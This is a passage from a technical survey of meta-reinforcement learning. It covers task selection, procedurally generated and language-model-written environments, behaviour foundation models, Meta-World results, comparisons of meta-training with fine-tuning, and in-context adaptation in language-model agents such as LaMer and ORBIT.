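$$a(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \mu(x) + k\,\sigma(x) - \theta|x-x'| - J_{\text{best}}(x')\big)\Big],$$

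where $\theta$ is the rate at which the score falls, $J_{\text{best}}(x')$ is the best score of any existing policy on task $x'$, and $k$ sets the bonus for uncertainty. The formula adds up how much a new policy should improve on the existing ones, and ignores tasks where it would be worse.

Suppose tasks range from 0 to 1, every policy scores 1 on its own task, and $\theta$ is 1. A first policy trained at 0.5 scores 0.75 on average. Training the second at 1, as far from 0.5 as possible, would raise the average by 0.063. Training it at 0.83 would raise the average by 0.083, because that policy would improve scores on tasks on both sides of 0.83.

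In 12 control problems with 100 tasks each, Cho and colleagues compared 15 MBTL policies with other ways of training, using three seeds. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Training | Policies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all tasks | 1 | 0.696 |
| A separate policy for every task | 100 | 0.809 |
| Randomly chosen tasks | 15 | 0.890 |
| MBTL | 15 | 0.900 |

In the best case, MBTL matched both the single policy and the 100 separate policies with 43 times fewer samples. On traffic problems, such as controlling signals, it used up to 30 times fewer. But choosing tasks at random came within 0.01 of MBTL on the control problems, so most of the improvement came from training several policies and reusing them, not from choosing the tasks well. Reuse helps partly because training sometimes goes wrong on a task that a policy trained on a neighbouring task can handle.

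These policies don't adapt from experience, and the developer has to know each task's number to choose a policy for it. The 43-fold figure therefore doesn't show how much task selection would save when training a single context-based agent. AdA's curriculum is closer to that case, but it selected from a pool of 25 billion generated tasks, so it reduced the practice the agent needed rather than the work of designing tasks.

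### Generating tasks from rules

With a procedural generator, designers write a set of rules once and a program combines them into tasks. XLand, the environment that AdA trained in, works this way but is not public. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) provides an open grid-world version of the idea.

To create a task, their program picks a goal, such as placing a red circle next to a green one. It then works backwards, choosing rules that produce the objects the goal requires. For example, a rule might turn a blue pyramid next to a purple square into a red circle. As in XLand, the program also adds rules that lead to dead ends, so that an agent can't succeed by trying every combination. The agent isn't shown the goal or the rules.

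With ten colours, seven types of object and up to 18 rules per task, the program can produce an enormous number of combinations. Nikulin and colleagues supply ready-made sets of one million or three million tasks. Their simulator can train an agent at almost a million steps per second on one graphics processor. AdA's 100 billion steps would take about 28 hours at that rate, although a grid is far simpler than AdA's 3D world.

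An RL² agent trained on the most varied set of a million tasks remained well short of optimal, even after one trillion steps of very fast simulation. When Nikulin and colleagues left some types of goal out of training, the agent did much worse on those types, even in the simplest set. A generator can produce more tasks with little extra work, but only of the kinds its designers included, so a person still has to add any new type of goal.

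### Environments written by language models

Language models can now do much of the programming. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had a coding agent produce five environments for an estimated $0.05 to $6 each. Four were faster versions of existing simulators. One of these, a Pokémon battle game, went from 681 training steps per second to about 15 million. The fifth was a new environment for a Pokémon card game, based on rules from official websites.

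The hard part is checking the result, because a small mistake in the physics or the rules can ruin training without causing a crash. Karten and colleagues test individual components first, then how the components work together, then whole episodes played side by side in the old and new versions. Finally, they train a policy in each version and test it in the other. When the coding agent translated the simulated half-cheetah using all four levels of tests, it succeeded after five attempts. With only whole-episode comparisons, the translation still had errors after 42 attempts, because the comparisons did not show which part was wrong.

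People still had to write the instructions and design the tests. The card game had no original program to compare with, so the coding agent's fast version was tested against a slower one built from the same rules. Both versions could get a rule wrong in the same way and still agree. An early attempt used rules from a different card game, but the component tests and a separate check of the rules caught the mistake.

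Environments that are easy to produce don't necessarily provide useful variety. According to *AutoGym* (2026), tasks that a language model writes in a single pass often look complicated but are easy for models of similar ability. AutoGym instead adjusts the parameters of its tasks according to how well models do on them. *RLAnything* (2026) also adjusts task difficulty automatically, while training both the policy and a reward model.

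Generated tasks that differ in kind can be more useful than a larger number of real ones. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares a language model trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with one trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four types of environment. The synthetic set gave better results on mathematics, which neither set covered, and on programming problems when the model had ten attempts at each. The experiment tested ordinary training rather than adaptation by context, but it supports the earlier evidence that the number of tasks is a poor measure of variety.

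### Learning before anyone defines a reward

A new environment still needs a reward function. Grigsby and colleagues expect rewards to become the main bottleneck, because environments are getting cheaper while it remains hard to anticipate everything people will ask an agent to do. A behaviour foundation model (BFM) addresses this by practising for many possible rewards in advance. It learns a list of features $\phi(s)$ for each state and assumes that any reward is approximately a weighted sum of them:

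$$r(s) \approx \phi(s)^\top z .$$

The vector $z$ describes the reward, much as part of the latent context does in other methods. During training, the algorithm draws many values of $z$ and trains a policy $\pi(a|s,z)$ to do well on each of the rewards they define. To judge an action, it learns the discounted sum of the features the agent can expect to encounter afterwards, written $\psi(s,a,z)$. The value of the action is then $\psi(s,a,z)^\top z$. When the agent later observes real rewards $r_i$ in states $s_i$, it only has to find the weights that fit them:

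$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \big(r_i - \phi(s_i)^\top z\big)^2 .$$

Suppose the features are the robot's coordinates, $\phi(s) = (x, y)$. The robot observes a reward of 0.6 at (1, 0) and 0.8 at (0, 1), so $z^* = (0.6, 0.8)$. With these weights, the predicted reward on the arc is highest at about 53 degrees, where the robot has never been. If an action leads to future features that add up to (2, 5), its value is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 5 = 5.2$.

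The method fails if no weighted sum of the features comes close to the reward. For example, a reward of 1 near a goal and 0 elsewhere is not a weighted sum of $x$ and $y$. Practical BFMs therefore learn many more features, between 160 and 256 in most of the experiments by Grigsby and colleagues. The training data must also cover a wide range of states, or the agent can't learn to reach the states where a new reward might be high.

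BFMs originally fitted $z$ to a large set of states already labelled with rewards. Grigsby and colleagues build on OptiBFM, a 2025 method that fits $z$ to the agent's own experience instead. The agent maintains a belief about $z$ and samples from that belief at every step, so it can adapt to a new reward under the same conditions as a meta-RL agent.

### Adding a context for the dynamics

A standard BFM works in only one environment. If the dynamics vary and the policy can't tell which ones it faces, it learns a compromise between them. Grigsby and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to copy recorded movements under varying wind and gravity. While getting up, it sometimes braced against wind that wasn't there and lost its balance. Its average error in joint position was 132.7, compared with 117.2 for a humanoid trained and tested without these variations. Adding a latent context for the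 dynamics reduced the error to 121.5.

Their full method, MetaBFM, has a context encoder of this kind. A transformer reads the recent states and actions, and learns to predict both the next state's representation and the action that led from one state to the next. Neither prediction requires rewards. MetaBFM also has a second critic, $Q_R$, and trains the policy to maximise

$$(1-\alpha)\,\psi^\top z + \alpha\, Q_R, \qquad\text{where } Q_R \text{ estimates future } (1-\beta)\,r_{\text{novelty}} + \beta\, r_{\text{task}} .$$

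The novelty reward encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar states, and the task reward is one that a designer has supplied. Training uses many values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and gives them to the policy as inputs, so the user can choose a mode afterwards:

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Fit $z$ to the observed rewards and act on it |
| 1 | 0 | Explore |
| 1 | 1 | Act as an ordinary meta-RL agent trained on the designer's rewards |

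A user can also switch modes during a trial. On a small version of ColorGrid with sparse rewards, exploring first and then acting on the fitted $z$ worked better than using $z$ throughout.

In a navigation problem called Wind, the agent has to find a hidden goal on a circle while an unknown wind pushes it off course. Grigsby and colleagues trained it with 80 winds and 80 goals, with no goals in the upper-left quarter. On new goals in the other three quarters, MetaBFM nearly matched ordinary meta-RL. On goals in the missing quarter, it did much better when it fitted $z$. It kept improving there for more than 20 episodes, although it had trained on trials of only three episodes. The reward in Wind rises steadily as the agent approaches the goal, so each step provides information about $z$. The test would be harder if the agent received a reward only at the goal.

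In the Walker experiment, the agent trained on 10,000 simulated two-legged bodies with different shapes, joints, motors and ground friction, but the only task reward was for walking forwards. Grigsby and colleagues then tested it on new bodies with six objectives. For walking forwards, MetaBFM's ordinary meta-RL mode did about as well as a standard meta-RL agent, and fitting $z$ did noticeably worse. For walking backwards, crouching and walking in a crouch, MetaBFM responded to the new rewards when it fitted $z$, but the standard agent did not. When fitting $z$, MetaBFM again kept improving well beyond the two episodes it had trained on.

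On Meta-World's ML45, MetaBFM matched ordinary meta-RL on the 45 training tasks, but its success rate on the five held-out manipulation tasks stayed near zero when it fitted $z$. Its meta-RL mode did not generalise to them either. Grigsby and colleagues then replaced the reward in all 50 environments with a simpler one for moving the gripper to a hidden position. Fitting $z$ now worked, and performance improved over many episodes. However, they had chosen only positions near those the agent reached while exploring the same environment. MetaBFM can thus pursue a new objective if the required behaviour is already within the agent's experience, but it did not acquire new manipulation skills in this test.

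The Meta-World results come from a single training run, and the others from at least three. Users also have to know which mode suits a new task. Grigsby and colleagues suggest testing the modes on validation tasks or developing a rule for choosing between them during a trial. Both options require extra work, and validation tasks need rewards too.

### Which part of the work each method removes

| Method | What it reduces | What people still have to provide |
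|---|---|---|
| VariBAD Dream | Number of rewards, by a modest amount | Enough real tasks to leave only narrow gaps |
| Latent mixing | Number of rewards | Tasks whose averages are also realistic |
| MBTL | Number of tasks to train on | A known number that describes each task |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Design effort per task | The types of rule and goal |
| Environments written by language models | Programming effort per environment | A specification and good tests |
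| MetaBFM | Number of rewards | Many environments, with experience of the necessary behaviour |

Generated environments provide the variety in dynamics that MetaBFM needs. A developer could have a language model write thousands of kitchens, reward the robot chef for a few basic jobs, and let it infer other objectives from the rewards it later receives. The Meta-World result suggests that if the chef never handled a whisk in training, a reward for beaten eggs would not be enough to teach it to beat them.

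## What happens on tasks unlike those in training, and is fine-tuning better?

Everything a context-based agent does on a new task comes from a procedure that meta-training fitted to the training tasks. If the new task is unlike those, the agent can misinterpret its experience and explore in the wrong places. It can also lack a skill the task requires. For example, a cooking agent that has never held a whisk needs to learn how to use one, in addition to finding out what its current task is.

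### Familiar readings of unfamiliar experience

After each transition, Bayes' rule rescales the agent's beliefs to sum to 1, so they don't show whether any known task fits the data well. Suppose an agent knows two tasks and considers them equally likely, but is facing a third. The latest transition has a probability of 0.001 under the first known task and 0.0001 under the second. Both predict it badly, but the agent's belief in the first rises to 91%, and to 99% after another transition like it, so more data makes the agent more confident in the wrong task.

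A trained encoder has a similar problem. It always outputs some latent context $z$, but the policy has learned to act only on values of $z$ that the training tasks produced. An unfamiliar transition may lead to a familiar $z$, in which case the agent behaves as if it were in the corresponding task, or to an unfamiliar $z$, in which case there is no reason to expect sensible behaviour. Context shift in recorded data is milder because only the behaviour that produced the context is unfamiliar.

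Exploration can make this worse. If the half-circle robot's goal is at the bottom of the circle, searching the upper arc rules out every task it was trained on, and exact Bayesian updating would then divide by zero. A network still produces an output, and the robot may well search the same arc again, because no training goal rewarded moving down. It would then never collect the one transition that could correct it. Even if someone carried it to the goal, its encoder would not have been trained on rewards there.

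### Meta-World

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, objected that most meta-RL benchmarks were too narrow to show whether an agent could learn anything really new. In a typical benchmark, the tasks differed in how fast or in which direction a simulated animal had to run. Such differences are parametric, meaning that one or two numbers describe them. The difference between reaching for a puck and opening a window is non-parametric, because no continuous parameter turns one task into the other.

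Each of Meta-World's 50 kinds of robot-arm task also varies parametrically, with random positions for the objects or the goal. If the positions were fixed, an agent could tell a door from a drawer by memorising where each one is. Varying them also makes the kinds overlap, so that from some starting positions, closing a drawer looks almost the same as pushing a block.

Meta-World has three tests of adaptation. In ML1, the agent trains on one skill, such as pushing, with 50 combinations of object and goal positions, and is tested on 10 new ones. It can't see the goal and has to find it by trial and error. In ML10 and ML45, the agent trains on 10 or 45 kinds of task and is tested on five others. Yu and colleagues chose the training tasks to resemble the held-out ones in structure. An attempt succeeds if the object is close to its goal at the end, typically within about 5 cm.

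These were the success rates in 2019:

| Method | ML10, training | ML10, held out | ML45, training | ML45, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 25% | 36% | 21% | 24% |
| RL² | 50% | 10% | 43% | 20% |
| PEARL | 43% | 0% | 11% | 30% |

No method succeeded in more than half its attempts, even on its training tasks. Yu and colleagues took PEARL's rise from 0% to 30% on held-out tasks as a sign that more training tasks help, but its success on the training tasks fell sharply at the same time. Each held-out average also covers only five kinds of task, so one easy kind can add as much as 20 percentage points. This may be why MAML did better on new tasks than on old ones.

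### What a more careful test found

New reward functions later replaced the original ones in Meta-World's software, and researchers kept comparing results from both versions. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) restored the old rewards alongside the new ones and tested MAML and RL² on each, with ten random seeds. The agents had ten episodes to adapt to a held-out task before the test.

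The versions differ greatly in scale. When the robot has to pick up and place an object, the old reward rises to about 1,200 per step and the new one to 10. MAML did about equally well with both. RL² matched MAML with the new rewards but did much worse with the old ones, performing at about its 2019 level. McLean and colleagues point out that RL² receives the raw reward as an input, so very large values make its network hard to train. MAML uses rewards only to compute its gradient, and a baseline refitted to each batch keeps their effect moderate. The size of the rewards therefore probably explains much of the 2019 gap between MAML and RL² on ML10.

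Even the better results were modest, and training on more kinds of task did not improve them. McLean and colleagues added an intermediate benchmark with 25 kinds of training task, and MAML's success was nearly the same with 10, 25 and 45 kinds.

For a sense of what "modest" means, *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* gives a breakdown by task. In this 2025 study, MAML succeeded in 21% of attempts on the training tasks and 13.2% on the held-out ones. The second figure is an average of very unequal results:

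| Held-out task | Success | Nearest training task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 42% | Open a door | 80% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 20% | Sweep an object | 25% |
| Open a drawer | 4% | Close a drawer | 55% |
| Place an object on a shelf | 0% | – | – |
| Pull a lever | 0% | – | – |

MAML transferred some skill from opening doors to closing them, but almost none from closing drawers to opening them. This may be because an arm can close a drawer by pushing anywhere on its front but has to get hold of the handle to open it. Training on the same object is evidently not enough if the new task needs a different movement. Success on the held-out tasks also peaked early in training, before MAML specialised in the training tasks.

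Newer methods such as the transformer ECET do better, but comparing success rates across papers is risky. *METTA* (2026) describes a convention in which agents see the goal's coordinates in ML10 and ML45 but not in ML1. An agent that sees the goal only has to identify the kind of task. In Meta-World+, meta-RL agents never see the goal. The time allowed for adaptation also differs. Meta-World+ gives agents ten practice episodes on a new task before scoring them, while You and Kurniawati score from the first step.

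The type of help an agent gets on a new task matters even more. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports 56.8% on new ML10 tasks and 37.5% on new ML45 tasks, but its method is fine-tuned on each new task and learns by imitation, so an agent can see how to open a drawer instead of having to discover how from rewards.

### Too few kinds, too disjoint or too hard to train on?

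The transformers of Kirsch and colleagues needed thousands of training tasks before they could learn new ones. Far below such a threshold, we would expect flat results like MAML's from 10 to 45 kinds of task, so those results don't show that the number of tasks is unimportant. ML10 and ML45 also hold out different tasks, which makes their results harder to compare. In *AMAGO-2*, Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024) consider it unrealistic to expect an agent to learn to adapt to new kinds of task from only 45 without further assumptions.

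Random positions give ML45 an unlimited number of tasks, but only 45 kinds of task. Similarly, in Banyan, new structures helped agents in a way that extra layouts did not.

McLean and colleagues also blame the gaps between the kinds of task. Disjoint tasks make meta-overfitting more likely, too. If a single observation shows whether the task involves a door or a drawer, training does little to make the agent learn an encoder that could interpret a new task.

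Poor results on the training tasks point to a third problem, optimisation. The designers of the newer rewards found that PPO could learn at least 45 of the 50 kinds of task separately, succeeding roughly 90% of the time after 20 million steps on each. You and Kurniawati trained on ML45 for 50 million steps in all, or about 1.1 million per kind. To make up for the difference, an agent would have to reuse what it learns on one task for others, but often the tasks interfere with each other instead. In the 2019 study, an agent that was told which task it faced and had a separate output layer for each succeeded 88% of the time on 10 kinds but only 36% on 50.

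AMAGO-2 addresses one source of interference, uneven returns across tasks. A critic normally minimises the squared error of its value estimates. Suppose it underestimates by 10% in two tasks whose true values are 1,000 and 10. The squared errors are 10,000 and 1, so training concentrates almost entirely on the first task. Even tasks with similar maximum returns have unequal returns during training, because the agent learns some faster than others.

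Dividing by each task's typical return would solve this, but it requires a task label, which a meta-RL agent is not supposed to need. AMAGO-2's critic instead passes each value $x$ through the function

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(1+|x|)$$

and predicts which of a fixed set of bins the result falls into. On this scale, the distance between 900 and 1,000 is 0.105, and the distance between 9 and 10 is 0.095. The two mistakes now count about equally. The policy learns by imitating those stored actions that the critic rates above the policy's own average. Only whether an action is better matters, not by how much, so the scale of the returns drops out here as well.

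With these changes, a transformer trained on ML45 for 100 million steps had more than twice the success rate of the original RL² after the same number of steps, and 1.4 times the rate RL² reached after 400 million. To check the explanation, AMAGO-2 also trained agents on five video games at once, then repeated the training with rewards in one game multiplied by 100 and in another divided by 10. Ordinary agents still learned the game with the inflated rewards but made no progress on the other four. Agents trained with the new losses were far less affected.

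However, the ML45 results are for the 45 training tasks. They show that uneven returns were a serious obstacle to learning many tasks together, but they don't show that removing this obstacle produces adaptation to new tasks. Other evidence suggests that removing it isn't enough. ECET's success rate on ML10's held-out tasks is less than half its rate on the training tasks, and MetaBFM's success rate on ML45's held-out tasks stayed near zero however much randomness the MetaBFM team added to its exploration. Better optimisation makes it possible to train on more kinds of task, and any adaptation to new tasks would then probably have to come from the larger number of kinds.

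### The case for ordinary fine-tuning

If meta-training doesn't prepare an agent for new kinds of task, its extra complexity is hard to justify for those tasks. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Abbeel and James, 2022) compares meta-training with a simpler method, which is to train one policy on all the training tasks and then continue ordinary reinforcement learning on the new task. The comparison uses three benchmarks with camera images or game screens as input.

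| Benchmark | Training tasks | New tasks | Steps on each new task | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinrun, a platform game | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels | 20 levels | 2 million | 5 |
| RLBench, a robot arm | 10 | 1, in each of 5 splits | – | 5 |
| Atari games | Up to 10 | 5 | 100,000 | 10 |

On Coinrun, the fine-tuned policy learned new levels fastest and reached the highest scores, regardless of the number of training levels. It beat Reptile, a gradient-based method similar to MAML, and RL² didn't improve at all on new levels. Training on more levels improved the policy's performance both before and after fine-tuning.

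On RLBench, the agents got a reward only for completing a task, and each training task came with five demonstrations. Fine-tuning did as well as Reptile on the new task and clearly better than PEARL and training from scratch, even without a demonstration of the new task. PEARL began at about the same level as the others and stayed there. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it never learned to use its context because the training tasks looked so different.

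The results on Atari were less favourable to pretraining of any kind. PEARL again failed to adapt, and training from scratch was competitive with all the pretrained agents. The games may have too little in common.

Context-based methods have a reasonable defence. In this comparison, Zhao and colleagues assume that an agent can recognise its task from one observation, which removes most of the need for a context. They also allow 2 million steps of practice on a new task, 5,000 times as many as the two 200-step episodes PEARL had in its original tests. RL² had the same 2 million steps on Coinrun but couldn't change its weights, and a recurrent memory is poorly suited to accumulating improvements over that many steps.

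Fine-tuning also doesn't teach an agent how to explore. A policy without memory, pretrained on all the half-circle goals, can do little better than walk to the same point every time. If a new goal is elsewhere, the policy gets no reward, so fine-tuning has nothing to reinforce until random variation in its actions takes it to the goal. A meta-trained agent searches along the half-circle and finds the goal in its first episode.

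This objection has limits, since fine-tuning coped with sparse rewards on RLBench. Movements such as reaching and grasping were probably common enough in training that the pretrained policy came across the new reward by using them. So pretraining can produce useful exploration as a by-product if familiar behaviour tends to lead to reward, but it won't produce a search whose only purpose is to gather information.

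The comparison is also small on the most diverse tasks. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ten training tasks may be too few to learn what adaptation requires, and they never ran all three meta-RL methods on the same benchmark. Their results justify including fine-tuning in any test on new kinds of task, but don't show how well meta-RL could do if it were trained on thousands of kinds.

### More tasks for a pretrained robot policy

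Robotics has since moved towards large pretrained models that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) continued training one such model, π0.5, by trial and error on between 1 and 144 simulated tasks. In each task the robot had to pick up a particular object in a particular room. The larger training sets had more objects and more rooms, up to 12 of each. Before this training, the model succeeded about 30% of the time.

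They compared three ways of learning from the robot's own attempts:

- Filtered fine-tuning trains the policy to repeat its successful attempts.
- Best-of-N leaves the policy alone, samples 32 possible actions and carries out the one that a trained critic rates highest.
- OGPO uses the critic to change the policy itself.

After training on a single task, the model usually got worse at picking up unfamiliar objects. Training on more tasks reversed this for the two methods that use a critic. Their success rates rose by up to 58 percentage points in new rooms and by up to 39 points with new objects, without any practice on the new tasks. Success rates rose much less with filtered fine-tuning.

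The choice of extra tasks mattered. Training on one object in 16 rooms hardly helped with new objects, while training on eight objects in one room each helped with both new objects and new rooms. A new room mostly changes what the robot sees, but a new object can require a different grasp. Gains were largest for objects that resembled the training ones. Best-of-N improved from 24% to 44% on wine bottles when the training set grew to 144 tasks and added bottle-shaped objects such as soap dispensers. OGPO usually did better than Best-of-N, but it stayed at around 10% on wine bottles, below the untrained model. Changing the policy can evidently damage skills that the new training doesn't cover.

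The robot tasks in LIBERO differ far more in their objects, movements and goals. Korniak and colleagues found no improvement on new LIBERO tasks after training on up to 64 others. Filtered fine-tuning made the model considerably worse on the new tasks, and Best-of-N made it slightly worse.

These experiments don't compare the policy with meta-RL. The written instruction identifies the task and the policy isn't updated on new tasks, so it neither infers the task nor explores. The experiments also used only three seeds per setting and no real robots. But they show that a policy can handle moderately new tasks without learned adaptation, given broad pretraining and varied practice. Roughly as in Meta-World, transfer was useful on tasks that needed movements similar to those in training, and there was little transfer to other tasks.

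### When each approach has the advantage

Whether fine-tuning is better depends mostly on how much the new tasks differ from the training tasks. If they differ only in ways that meta-training covered, such as the position of a goal, a context-based agent can adapt within an episode or two, and fine-tuning would waste time. On a new kind of task, current context-based agents mostly fail, and more experience often doesn't help because their weights can't change. Fine-tuning can keep improving the agent, but for tasks as different as two Atari games, it may have little advantage over training from scratch.

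Limits on interaction can rule out fine-tuning. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 40 seconds to complete 400 steps and more than two days to complete 2 million. Two days of trial and error may be acceptable in a simulator, but probably not in a customer's kitchen. Demonstrations or a good pretrained model can shorten the process, but someone has to supply them.

Finally, meta-training makes more sense when new tasks are frequent, as the break-even formula implies. If meta-training takes 100 million more steps than ordinary pretraining, and each successful adaptation saves 2 million steps of fine-tuning, it breaks even after about 50 new tasks. If adaptation works on only one task in ten and the rest need fine-tuning, that rises to about 500.

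The two approaches can also be combined. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xiong, Zintgraf and others, which found that adding gradient updates at test time helps context-based agents handle variations outside their training range. An agent could try its context first and fine-tune only if that fails. This would add a few hundred steps. Its developers should judge failure by the return the agent earns, because its belief about the task can be confident but wrong.

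## Do language-model agents learn to adapt in the same way?

A large language model can change its behaviour on a new task without changing its weights, because its output depends on everything in its input. If the input includes the model's earlier attempts and their results, the model has the same kind of context as RL² or AdA. Since late 2025, several groups have trained language models to use that context better by applying reinforcement learning over repeated attempts at each task. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) places two of these methods, LaMer and ORBIT, within meta-RL.

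### Text as context

Suppose a language model controls the robot chef and fails to make an omelette because it can't find the whisk. Its input for the next attempt includes what it did, what it saw and the fact that it failed. The input often also includes a reflection, a note the model wrote about what went wrong and what to try next. Each attempt is an episode, the attempts together form a trial, and the input text is the context.

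A reflection is a written note that compresses experience, much as the latent context $z$ does. A pretrained model can use the note straight away and a person can read it, whereas $z$ is a short list of numbers that only a policy trained on it can use.

Pretraining makes an even bigger difference. The agents trained from random weights could learn what to expect from a new task only through their training tasks. Pretraining has already exposed a language model to text about kitchens, mazes and card games, so much of its prior comes from text.

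A record of earlier episodes in a model's input can be enough for some adaptation. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, without further training, on 20 new text games with hidden rules. The rules can contradict what the models have read. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. When Claude Opus 5 lost its memory after each episode, its score fell by 5.1 points between the first and last episodes. With the full record of earlier episodes in its input, its score rose by 11.4 points. For Kimi K3, the changes were 0.3 points without memory and 16.9 points with the full record.

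Models can also fail to use helpful context. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) had models play ten number-guessing games in a row. The target was always one of the same three numbers between 1 and 1,000. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly began later games with a new binary search. In a version with a wider range, Gemini wrote that all nine earlier targets lay between 1,461 and 2,278, then guessed 5,365, the middle of the full range.

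### LaMer: rewarding a useful failure

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, introduced LaMer, which trains a model on whole trials:

1. The agent attempts a task. If it succeeds, the trial ends.
2. If it fails, a prompt asks it to write a reflection with a plan for the next attempt.
3. The failed attempt and the reflection go into the input, and the agent starts again from the same initial state. It has three attempts in all.
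4. The algorithm runs eight trials on the same task, compares their returns, and makes the more successful actions more likely. The reward from the next attempt also trains the reflection.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would give a failed attempt no credit for finding something useful. LaMer adds the returns of later episodes. For step $t$ of episode $n$, with episodes numbered from 0 to $N-1$, the return is

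$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)},$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return from that step to the end of its own episode, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the full return of a later episode, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ discounts later episodes. Success earns 10 points, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is normally 0.6. If the agent succeeds only on its third attempt, actions in that attempt get a return of 10, those in the second get 6 and those in the first get 3.6, ignoring discounting within episodes.

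The discount determines how much exploration is worth. Suppose an agent can either explore on its first attempt and be sure to succeed on the second, or guess on every attempt with a 40% chance of success. With $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0.6$, the two strategies are worth almost the same, 6.0 and 5.96. With 0.9, exploring is worth 9.0 and guessing 7.3. In the experiments, values around 0.6 worked best on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and on Webshop, a simulated online shop. MineSweeper, where the agent has to locate hidden mines, benefited from 0.9.

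Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and compared LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest of four ordinary RL algorithms. GiGPO got 24 independent episodes per task in each update, to match LaMer's eight trials of three. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Environment | RL, first attempt | RL, within three | RL with memory, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
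|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

The paper's abstract reports that LaMer improves on ordinary RL by 11% on Sokoban, 14% on MineSweeper and 19% on Webshop. The detailed results show gains of about 12, 19 and 14 percentage points, so the last two figures in the abstract seem to be swapped. On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than RL on the first attempt but overtook it on the second.

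LaMer also stayed ahead on puzzles harder than those it had trained on, by about 10 points with the most boxes in Sokoban and 5 points with the most mines in MineSweeper. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Jiang and colleagues trained on four kinds of chore and tested on two others. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, against 58.1% for RL, and on 50.2% of tasks that involved placing two objects, against 36.0%. Both kinds are closely related to the training chores, which included heating an object and placing a single one.

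Training took about twice as long as ordinary RL, because the attempts in a trial have to run one after another.

### More attempts, longer input or learned adaptation?

Neither more tries nor longer input fully explains the LaMer agent's advantage over the RL agent. Both agents had three tries. When Jiang and colleagues gave the RL agent the same memory of past attempts and reflections, it closed about a third of the gap on Sokoban, just over a quarter on MineSweeper and none of it on Webshop. However, the RL agent had never trained with such a memory, so the comparison can't separate the effect of crediting later episodes from the effect of practice at reading the memory.

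LaMer's agent may also simply vary its attempts more. The score counts a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeds, which favours variety. If an agent had a 44.1% chance on every MineSweeper board and each attempt were independent, it would solve 82.5% of boards within three attempts without learning anything from its failures. Some boards are harder than others, so the actual figure would be lower, but LaMer's 74.4% doesn't rule this explanation out. Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer's attempts were more varied than the RL agent's.

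Results with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, are another reason for caution. On Sokoban, LaMer solved 20.3% of puzzles within three attempts, compared with 6.3% for RL, but it had already solved 17.6% on the first attempt. Most of its advantage came from playing better on the first attempt, not from adapting between attempts.

The cleanest controlled comparison is in LatentGym. Mittal and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on single games and another on sequences of ten games that shared a hidden rule, with the total score over the sequence as the reward. In number guessing, both agents scored roughly 0.35 points in the first game. By the tenth, the sequence-trained agent scored 0.63 and the other 0.31.

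They then let one agent play the first few games and handed its full history to the other. Given the same history, the sequence-trained agent earned 13% to 30% more in the remaining games than the single-game agent. Differences in input length or the number of earlier attempts can't explain this, since both were identical. Histories collected by the sequence-trained agent were also more useful, but only by 0.7% to 17%. Training therefore mainly improved how the agent used evidence in number guessing, which makes sense because every solved round reveals one of the recurring numbers, however the agent found it. In other games, the balance between gathering and using evidence varied.

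### ORBIT: training on some games, testing on others

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer to games not used in training. Its method, ORBIT, trained on 512 instances each of rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The test used 256 instances each of Maze, where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, and Mastermind, where it has to work out a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses.

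ORBIT is simpler than LaMer. In each trial, the agent gets three episodes on the same instance, with the complete record in its input and no prompt to reflect. The reward for a trial is the number of successful episodes, and the algorithm compares it with the average of four trials on that instance. If those trials contain 0, 1, 1 and 2 successes, every action in the last trial gets a credit of +1 and every action in the first gets −1. An exploratory move therefore gets positive credit if its trial beats the average, but so does a useless move in the same trial.

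The main comparison used Qwen3-8B. The RL baseline trained on the same five games but got its reward for single episodes. These are the success rates in the third episode alone, so variety by itself earns no bonus for earlier lucky attempts:

| Test game | Untrained model | Ordinary RL | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

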